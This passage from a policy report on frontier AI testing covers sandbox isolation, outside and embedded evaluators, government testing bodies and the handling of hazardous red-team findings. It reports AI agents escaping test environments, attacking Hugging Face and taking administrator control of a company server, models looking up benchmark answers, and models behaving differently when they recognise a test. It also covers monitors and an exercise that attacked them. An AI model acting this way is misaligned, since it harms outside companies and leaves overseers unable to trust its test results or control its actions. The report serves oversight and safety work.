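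One assessment can cover many runs of the same kind. Developers should repeat it when they test a more capable model or add a tool or network connection, because earlier failed escape attempts are little evidence that the new setup is secure.

OpenAI's July restart would have failed at least the second condition, because the package server could still reach the internet. Anthropic's misconfigured tests would have failed the third.

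### Does isolation spoil the test?

Testers have good reason to want some network access. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without access may seem less capable than it is. OpenAI says it allowed limited access because some tasks needed web browsing or software packages.

Testers can replace much of this access by copying the necessary packages and web pages onto a server with no outside connection. If a missing package causes failures, they can add it and rerun those tasks, as they would after any other spurious failure. This takes some time, but it puts nobody outside the test at risk.

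Isolation can also make scores more accurate because it stops agents from looking up the answers. Some models looked up answers on Cybench, and the ExploitGym agents tried to.

Testers can also switch off a model's refusals and still supervise it. A filter that blocks hacking lowers the score on a hacking test, but a monitor that acts only when an agent leaves the permitted network should hardly affect the score. OpenAI took the system it uses to review agents' actions in its products, ran it on a sample of the July runs, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI did this after the fact and knew what it was looking for, so the system might do worse against a new kind of escape.

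A harder problem with simulation is that the model may recognise it. The model may then attack more freely because nothing is real, or behave better because it is being watched. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so Astra's 29.2% does not predict how often it would attack real targets. Testers can make a simulation more convincing, but even the best one is much smaller than the internet it imitates.

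A few questions may require a live connection, such as how an agent behaves on websites that change every day. For these, the tester can keep the product's normal safeguards on and have a person approve any action that affects an outside system. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if the original rate were 30% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about three compromises in 1,000 runs.

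Tests of a model's maximum hacking ability need its safeguards off, so these tests should stay isolated even if that makes them less realistic. The developer can allow for the lost realism with a wider safety margin around the capability threshold. Too wide a margin may delay a release or impose unnecessary safeguards, but this mostly affects the developer, whereas a mistake in a test with a live connection can harm a company that never agreed to take part.

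## Who should run the tests, and what they must be given

A developer's own staff could run every test described so far and usually know the model best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, though they may get only a few days with the model or work under a contract that lets the developer edit their report.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three uses for outside assessments: confirming a developer's claims, testing them with independent methods, and adding expertise that the developer lacks. How independent a tester needs to be depends on the use. Close ties to the developer do little harm when a virologist is writing test questions, but much more when the tester's job is to confirm the developer's claims.

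### Four conditions that a reader can check

Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, set out four conditions for useful outside testing. In this submission for the think tank IAPS, they asked NIST to recommend that developers give outsiders enough access, independence, expertise and resources. "Enough" is hard to check, but a reader can check the answers to more specific questions:

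| Condition | What to ask | An answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which versions of the model did the testers get? Could they read its raw reasoning and fine-tune it? | Only the public product |
| Independence | Who chose the testers, paid them and set the scope? Who may publish, and who may veto? | The developer approves the final text |
| Expertise | Who did the work, and what have they done in this field before? | A firm's name, with no description of the team |
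| Resources | How many weeks of work, how much computing power, and what limits on the number of requests? | A few days just before launch |

**Access.** Ee and colleagues warned that a commercial API, the interface that connects customers' software to a model, may not give testers enough information. They wanted developers or public bodies to build "research APIs" that also allow fine-tuning and comparison between related models.

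Independence also depends on how the developer chooses its testers. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that any competent firm has a 50% chance of judging it to be below. If the developer privately consults five firms, and their judgements are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will give the answer it wants. Publishing only that firm's result would be misleading even if all five firms were honest.

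To stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people who move between a developer and an auditor observe a cooling-off period. A developer can take a simpler step now by naming its testers before they start.

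Testers may also need some privacy from the developer. If a company can read every prompt, it can patch the model against those exact prompts or train on the questions, and the next score will improve even if the model is no safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on the developer's security and often overlooked testers' privacy, which makes results harder to trust.

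Developers may be unable to hire experts whose work depends on classified knowledge. For expertise on weapons, Ee and colleagues suggest working with the government agencies that have it, or paying more for specialists.

**Resources** include time. Ee and colleagues cite GPT-4's six months of pre-release evaluation as a rough benchmark. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If they had divided the agents' 70,000 messages and files among themselves and done nothing but read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each.

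The three researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. There is reason to read Mother Jones' criticism carefully, because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the problem themselves.

Evaluators can become less independent when they take more resources from the developer. Ee and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for evaluations or supply the computing power.

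### What each level of access can prove

| What the tester has | What the tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | A particular harmful answer or jailbreak is possible | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A helpful-only model | The model can do at least this much | Whether further training would add more, or the model held back |
| The model's raw reasoning | Why many runs failed, and whether the model mentioned cheating or being tested | Anything that the model did not write down |
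| Permission to fine-tune | Roughly what a thief or a user of open weights could get from it | Whether the developer's account of training is true |
| Training data and checkpoints | Whether the test questions leaked, and when a behaviour first appeared | Whether staff follow the safety policy |
| Access like an employee's | Whether the company follows its own rules and records its incidents | Anything that staff deliberately hide |

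Each row assumes that the tester also has the access in the rows above it.

Even METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, relied on OpenAI for some of the benchmark scores behind its conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading companies to soon reach AAL-2, which requires auditors to see more private information and review the whole company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

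Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from more auditing. The levels are still useful because they show how much a reader has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues also say that an audit finding should lapse automatically when an assumption behind it stops being true. For example, if testers examined a model without web access, their finding should lapse when the developer gives the model that access.

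Under draft European rules, the European Commission could demand access to a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and everything the developer's employees can use. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supports this because tests through an API can miss risks.

Deeper access makes a leak more damaging, so how much access testers get should depend on what they are testing. They can test refusals without the weights, but they need the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model on the test questions, because they can't establish that through prompts alone.

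### Five kinds of tester

The ratings below are rough judgements about typical cases. A federally funded research centre does research for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement, and is often attached to a university.

| | Developer's own team | Hired firm | Nonprofit or academic group | Government institute | Federally funded research centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low at first |
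| Domain skill | Uneven | High in its speciality | High in AI, uneven elsewhere | High, including classified subjects | High in defence and cybersecurity |
| Independence from the developer | Low | Low to medium | Medium to high | High | High |
| Security | High | Varies | Varies | High | High |
| Speed | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Power to make a finding count | High, if managers listen | Low | Medium, through publication | High, if it can publish or has legal powers | Depends on its sponsor |

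#### The developer's own team

Only the developer can test every checkpoint, look up what the model saw in training, and stop a run the same afternoon a problem appears. Outside testers who arrive a month before release come too late to do any of this during the earlier months of internal use.

When an internal team fails, it is usually because its members have got used to warnings. OpenAI's staff had warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they were also responsible for keeping the work going. A developer can reduce this problem by having the testing team report directly to the board and giving it authority to stop a run.

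#### A hired firm

A specialist firm can start quickly because it already has its own tools. Irregular had a set of 226 cyber challenges for testing GPT-6 Astra, and few developers would want to build and maintain such a collection themselves. A firm can also spread the cost of its specialists over several customers.

An evaluator hired by the developer wants the next contract, so it has a reason to describe a bad result gently or accept a narrow scope. The conflict is worse if it also sells other services to the developer. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other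 significant commercial business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Faculty could do useful testing for Anthropic, but someone else should confirm Anthropic's claims.

A firm's own test environment can also be unsafe, as Irregular's was. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in tests run by two outside partners.

#### A nonprofit or academic group

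A nonprofit with its own money can keep operating if it loses a developer's goodwill. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. In each of two three-week exercises, METR also found several weaknesses that the companies had missed. In March, one of its researchers attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring the company's agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with Redwood Research.

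The usual weakness of an outside testing group is that it needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. It may accept bad terms because it would otherwise get no access, or because it hopes for better terms next time. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this, which helps, but readers can't tell whether the condition changed the text.

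An outside group's review sometimes covers less than readers may assume. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) assesses part of an Anthropic risk report that relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it told readers that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

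Academic groups often know a field such as virology more deeply, but they tend to be slower, and a university laboratory may not be a suitable place to keep an unreleased model.

### What came of the embedded-evaluator pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's premises or systems with standing access. This arrangement is meant to combine an outsider's independence with much of an employee's knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

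Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the developer time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but there should be a deadline, or the fix could delay publication indefinitely.

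On 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have a company employee watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once.

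Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text.

Developers reasonably fear leaks, because an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could reveal details that a competitor would pay for. But a training method can be both a trade secret and the cause of a dangerous behaviour. If the developer alone decides which passages of a report are confidential, it can remove the evidence for a finding even if it leaves the finding in.

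#### The published terms

The agreements that followed differ greatly. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mother Jones, and the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo Research's terms at length.

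| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | A few models, their raw reasoning, and selected alignment evaluations and transcripts |
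| Who can limit it | Anthropic, in the excluded areas | OpenAI, for reasons of feasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI, which decides on every further request |
| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

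METR has the best terms for checking a company's claims, but Anthropic offers those terms only at the highest of its three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. METR and the AI research company Goodfire will also work with OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, according to OpenAI, the four organisations will get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data. But METR will begin by studying misaligned behaviour in one large training run, which is less than it had proposed.

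Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A developer can benefit from such a partner but shouldn't count the partnership as independent confirmation.

Critics objected most to the limits on conversations. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has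 no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can't publish this unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself.

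Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said colleagues had no good answer when he asked why OpenAI was still negotiating access that Altman had already promised. Zvi thinks the dismissals, justified or not, could discourage other staff from helping outside evaluators.

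OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is especially limiting because a research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them.

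Other developers should let evaluators describe the limits on their work, as the pilots do. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve its staff. It will record its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If every evaluator recorded their conditions this way, readers could compare the terms directly and see what developers had refused, although this wouldn't give evaluators more access.

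### Can government do it?

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for income and can ask other agencies what they know about likely attackers. CAISI has agreements with five developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers have given it models with reduced safeguards, and its interagency task force can bring in specialists from across government. Developers can quickly fix the flaws it finds, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

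The centre is also small and unstable, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) shows. Its director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the effect on the centre's findings is unknown because the former officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific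 questions.

The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. If a deep test on the scale of METR's example protocol costs $3 million, the whole budget would pay for three a year, so most of the centre's evaluations must have been much smaller, unless others covered part of the cost.

UK AISI has roughly $80 million a year in the same comparison. It can build its own cyber ranges, spend months on one company's safeguards and publish results that developers might not like. UK AISI is good evidence that a government can do this work well. But it does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe, because it considers the science too new. It also depends on developers for its deepest access, and a future government could cut its budget.

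A government that wants a credible testing institute should protect it from politicians as well as companies. It could appoint the director for a fixed term and require a public summary of each evaluation by a set date. If the institute withheld a result, people would at least know that it existed.

Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn questions what government testers are for if developers also hire outside evaluators. One answer is that they can run the tests that require classified information and check the evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The government would then not have to examine every model itself.

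### Research centres as assessors

Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) set up a voluntary system in which agencies use a classified benchmark to decide whether a model has advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch mistakes.

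The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. It suggests centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The assessors would examine the evidence, but the agencies would still make the final decision. The US government's FedRAMP programme divides the work similarly when it approves cloud services.

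The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money and have no stake in the result. This makes them better suited than a hired firm to tests involving classified weapons data, and probably more stable than a small institute whose director keeps changing.

The centres' main disadvantage is that they may be slow. The order asks developers to provide a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. If a centre needs ten days to install the model and learn how to use it, it loses at least a third of that time. The federation acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money but considers both manageable. Standing agreements with each developer would help, because staff could practise on earlier models.

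A research centre is also less independent of its sponsor than of the developer. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors under this proposal. A centre could catch technical errors, but it might hesitate to embarrass the department that funds it. A different sponsor, or a duty to send dissenting findings to Congress, would make the centre a stronger check.

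### Protecting people who test without an invitation

All these testers work with the consent of the developer or the government, but people without that consent also find many flaws. A student who finds a universal jailbreak may have broken the product's terms of use, and a researcher who tests an agent's access to other systems may have broken anti-hacking law. If reporting the flaw could lead to a ban or a lawsuit, they may keep quiet or publish it anonymously, and the developer will learn about it later.

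The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts that promotes better legal conditions for security research, responded to NIST's request for information on red teaming. It later urged a new task force to protect legitimate security research and consult the people who do it. Many of the council's members deploy or test AI, so they would gain from this protection. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* also called for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions.

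An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues would protect only those who follow established good practice, and would avoid leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. Reasonable conditions would be that testers use their own accounts, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, keep no one else's data and tell the developer privately before they publish. These conditions would exclude an attacker who steals files.

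Companies can authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems without waiting for a law. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne launched a framework for doing this, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). But a company can waive only its own legal claims. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or another company from suing if the researcher reached that company's systems through an AI agent.

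Legal protection also doesn't give testers access to anything beyond the public product. It can make safeguard testing much broader, but it won't help anyone measure what the model could do without safeguards.

### Who should lead and who should check

No tester in the comparison is good at everything, so each part of the programme needs someone to do the work and someone else to check it.

| Component | Lead | Checker | Reason |
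|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models and thresholds | Developer | Government institute | The developer knows the model, and agencies know more about likely attackers |
| Deep capability probing | Developer | Nonprofit with a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune | The developer can start during training, and a second team may find methods it missed |
| Automated evaluations | Developer | Nonprofit or academic group with its own private questions | The developer can test every checkpoint, and private questions expose leaks and over-tuning |
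| Uplift studies | Academic group or hired laboratory | Separate academic group that reviews the plan before the trial | The work needs trained staff, and the choice of endpoint can decide the result |
| Safeguard testing | Hired specialists | Government institute, then a public bounty | Specialists can log their hours, and others may find different flaws |
| Tests that use classified information | Government institute | Federally funded research centre | Both can hold the data, and neither depends on the developer for money |
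| Containment of the tests | Whoever runs the test | Security firm that did not build the environment | Builders tend to overlook their own mistakes |
| Compliance with the developer's own safety rules | Embedded nonprofit | Board committee that receives the unredacted report | The check needs internal records, and the board can order changes |

The developer leads much of the early work because no one else is involved at that stage. This is acceptable if an outside checker can repeat part of the work and publish any disagreement. A checker who reads only the developer's summary can judge whether the argument makes sense but can't verify the evidence.

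A small developer may not be able to afford every check. It should start with those that could change a decision.

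## Handling findings too sensitive to publish

A successful red team produces material that an attacker would want. If virologists spend a month getting a model to correct failed laboratory work, their notes contain the corrections. Such notes are an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The developer needs the notes to repair the model and to warn other people at risk. It must also convince outsiders that the testing was good without showing them everything the testers found.

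### What counts as sensitive

| Material | How it could help an attacker | When the developer could release it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs, such as correct advice on making a toxin | The attacker can follow them directly | Possibly never |
| Threat models with the missing steps filled in | They show which steps are hard and how to get past them | Possibly never |
| Test questions and answers | The answers may be hazardous, and leaked questions can inflate a later model's score | After retiring the test, if the answers are harmless |
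| Unrepaired weaknesses in safeguards | Anyone can copy a working jailbreak | After the repair, once other developers have checked their own models |
| The helpful-only model | It answers requests that the public model refuses | Not while it is more capable than the models anyone can download |

A completed threat model can be dangerous even if every step in it comes from a published paper, because the red team has put the steps in order and noted which ones usually fail. The developer should therefore judge it by what someone could do with the whole document, rather than by how dangerous each sentence looks.

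Many findings are sensitive only because they would embarrass the developer. Publishing that a developer tested its safeguards for only three days, or that its staff ignored an alarm, would hurt the company but would hardly help anyone build a weapon. Trade secrets are a separate category. Each restricted file should state why it is restricted, so that nobody can pass off an embarrassment as a hazard. A useful check is to ask what a capable stranger could do after reading the file that they could not do before. If nobody can answer in a sentence or two, the file probably isn't an information hazard.

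### From discovery to release

The tester should label a finding's sensitivity as soon as they discover it. Within a week, copies of an unlabelled dangerous transcript may be in a bug tracker, a chat channel and the logs of the model that graded it. A tester who is unsure can choose the stricter label and have a second person review it within a couple of days. Each label also needs a later review date, because otherwise nobody has much reason to remove it.

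Only people who need the finding for a particular job should see it. Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking a file or losing it to a hacker. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with 10 readers and about 63% with 200.

The developer should store these files on a separate system that its ordinary email, chat and coding tools can't reach, and it has to keep them out of its training data. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) recommended that NIST treat an AI model itself as a possible insider threat. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's own servers. A developer should therefore keep its AI agents, as well as most of its staff, from accessing a store of jailbreaks and hacking methods.

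The developer should then tell whoever can act on the finding. A government agency with cleared specialists should hear about a new weapons capability, other developers about a jailbreak that may work on their models, and a software company about a flaw in its product. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to report dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards to the authorities, where appropriate. The developer should arrange the contacts and a secure channel before testing starts. This is especially important for nuclear weapons, because under US law some design information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A tester who gets a plausible weapon design from a model should stop and call the agency before making copies.

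After the developer repairs the weakness, the original testers check the repair. New testers can look for variations without seeing the original exploit, which limits access to it and makes them more likely to search elsewhere.

Finally, the developer releases findings that are no longer dangerous. People who report software flaws commonly give the maker 90 days before they publish. A similar deadline suits a jailbreak, which stops working once the developer fixes the model, but not a recipe for a toxin, which works just as well after the fix.

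### One finding, five audiences

Suppose an outside biologist finds a way to phrase requests so that a public chatbot helps troubleshoot growing a dangerous pathogen. It works in 14 of 20 reruns. The biologist stops there because more answers would create more hazardous information without changing any decision. The biologist then labels the transcripts and calls the developer's duty contact.

| Audience | What it receives | What it does not receive |
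|---|---|---|
| Test team | The transcripts, settings and results of the reruns | Other teams' findings |
| Developer's leadership | The type of harm, the success rate, the products affected, and the options for restricting or repairing them | The biological answers |
| Government body | The full transcripts and the experts' opinion of them | Customer data and unrelated trade secrets |
| Other developers | The framing, demonstrated on a harmless request, and signs of its use to look for in their logs | The name of the pathogen and the answers |
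| The public | The type of flaw, the dates of discovery and repair, the hours of testing and the result of the retest | The answers, and the framing while it still works on any major model |

Leaders can decide to restrict a product from a summary, without reading instructions for growing a pathogen. But a bland summary could hide how serious the finding is, so someone who doesn't report to the product team should read the original and check that the summary is fair. The government body needs the transcripts because its specialists may know things the developer's experts don't, such as whether the advice solves a problem that held up a past weapons programme.

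The hardest decision is when to warn competitors. If the developer warns six companies and ten people at each read the warning, 60 more people know about the finding. At the same leak rate as before, that adds about a 2.5% chance of a leak during the month in which everyone makes repairs. On this rough comparison, the developer should send the warning if the chance that an attacker will find the same framing within the month is more than 2.5%, which it probably is for a chatbot with millions of users.

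### What a trusted third party does

A trusted third party is a body outside the developer that is cleared to receive or hold sensitive findings under agreed security rules. It can keep test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It can review the evidence behind a developer's claim and tell the public whether it supports the claim. It can also pass warnings between developers that would rather not talk to each other directly, or put a developer in touch with experts who have security clearance.

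Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, is an example of the last of these. Much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is classified, so a company can't easily tell which answers to block. The agency tested Anthropic's models and prepared a list of warning signs that it could show the company's engineers without revealing classified information. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, which it announced in 2025. Outsiders can't check how well the list covers the real dangers without access to the classified information.

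More developers may now be able to work this way. CDO Magazine reports that the agreements CAISI signed with developers in 2026 also provide for testing in classified settings.

Before sending a sensitive finding to a third party, a developer should find out who vetted the third party's staff and whether an outside firm has recently audited its security. The third party should also have a legal duty to protect the finding, with penalties for a leak and a clear plan for responding to a court order or public-records request. It should have no commercial interest in the finding, so a consultancy that also works for the developer's rivals would be a poor choice even if its staff were honest.

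#### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-known channel for sharing such findings between competitors. In March 2025, its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, such as improving safeguards and designing tests. Companies need this restriction because warning rivals about a dangerous capability may also reveal something about how the model was built.

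According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum has used the channel to develop test data and guidance on dual-use prompts, and it plans to produce tools too sensitive for general release. But its public updates don't include how many warnings members sent, how quickly they arrived or how many led to a fix, so the forum's description of the first year as "promising" is hard to check.

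Judged by the tests for a third party, the forum is well placed to pass on warnings but badly placed to verify claims, because the AI industry supports it. In June 2026 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A jailbreak that works on their models may also work on those of xAI or a Chinese developer, but the forum would not alert either of them. It wants to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

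Legal uncertainty is another obstacle to sharing. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress for clearer guidance in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Companies need to know what they can share under antitrust and export control law, and when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. A company lawyer who is unsure about any of this will probably advise sharing less.

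The forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from formal incident reports to a government, so that joining a sharing scheme does not trigger a legal duty to report. This makes sense for early warning signs, because companies might otherwise keep quiet until they were certain. But if the law already requires a developer to report an event, telling competitors about it shouldn't replace that report.

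### Testing without showing the questions or the model

An evaluator that sends private questions through a developer's ordinary service has to trust the developer not to keep them, while a developer that hands over its model's weights risks losing control of them. On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for this problem. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to test AI systems when the data, models or questions have to stay confidential, and the work is meant to inform voluntary standards. NIST mentions national security as one reason for confidentiality, but its only specific example of what to measure is AI's effect on workforce productivity, so the agreement is not evidence that CAISI can already test weapons knowledge in this way.

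The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory stays encrypted while programs run. Even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

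1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts it with software that both sides can inspect, including OpenMined's PySyft. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides obtain the signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect. If it doesn't match, they send nothing.
3. Each side can upload a fake version of its model or questions, which lets the other write code that will work with the real one.
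4. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and each adds its own code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts that contain trade secrets, but software checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both approve, the test runs. The result goes to whichever side they agreed on.

#### The first real use

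On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first double-blind evaluation of a company's private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

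The pilot gave weaker protection than the design is meant to give. An enclave is secure if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and outsiders could not rebuild every piece of the software to check its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, acknowledge these limits. An evaluator that seriously suspects a developer of cheating should ask to use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

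Getting people to agree takes much longer than the computing, to which encryption adds less than 5%. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial that used an old public model and five rows of public data as stand-ins for Anthropic's and UK AISI's secrets. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, but the computers needed just over one minute of that. For real secrets, the lawyers and code reviewers need far longer, and Trask and colleagues still consider this the main bottleneck.

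The method is best suited to automated tests with private questions. It is awkward for deep probing, because both sides have to approve new code whenever the tester wants to try something different. The developer also does not get the transcripts it would need to fix a weakness, so the evaluator has to describe the problem separately. Someone still has to read the answers or trust software to grade them. If the answers contain hazardous biological information, the evaluator's staff need to handle them as carefully as the developer would.

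An enclave doesn't make an evaluator independent. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the basic OpenMined workflow, in which a researcher proposes questions and the model's owner approves them. A developer can therefore refuse a test it expects to fail. It could also upload a safer model than the one it sells. To rule this out, the evaluator would need a fingerprint of the weights in the enclave and proof that the product uses the same weights.

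### How secure is secure enough?

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights from theft. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND has since adapted the levels to cover the methods developers use to improve their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take to protect those methods. The table combines the attackers from the first report with the measures from the second.

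| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for protecting know-how |
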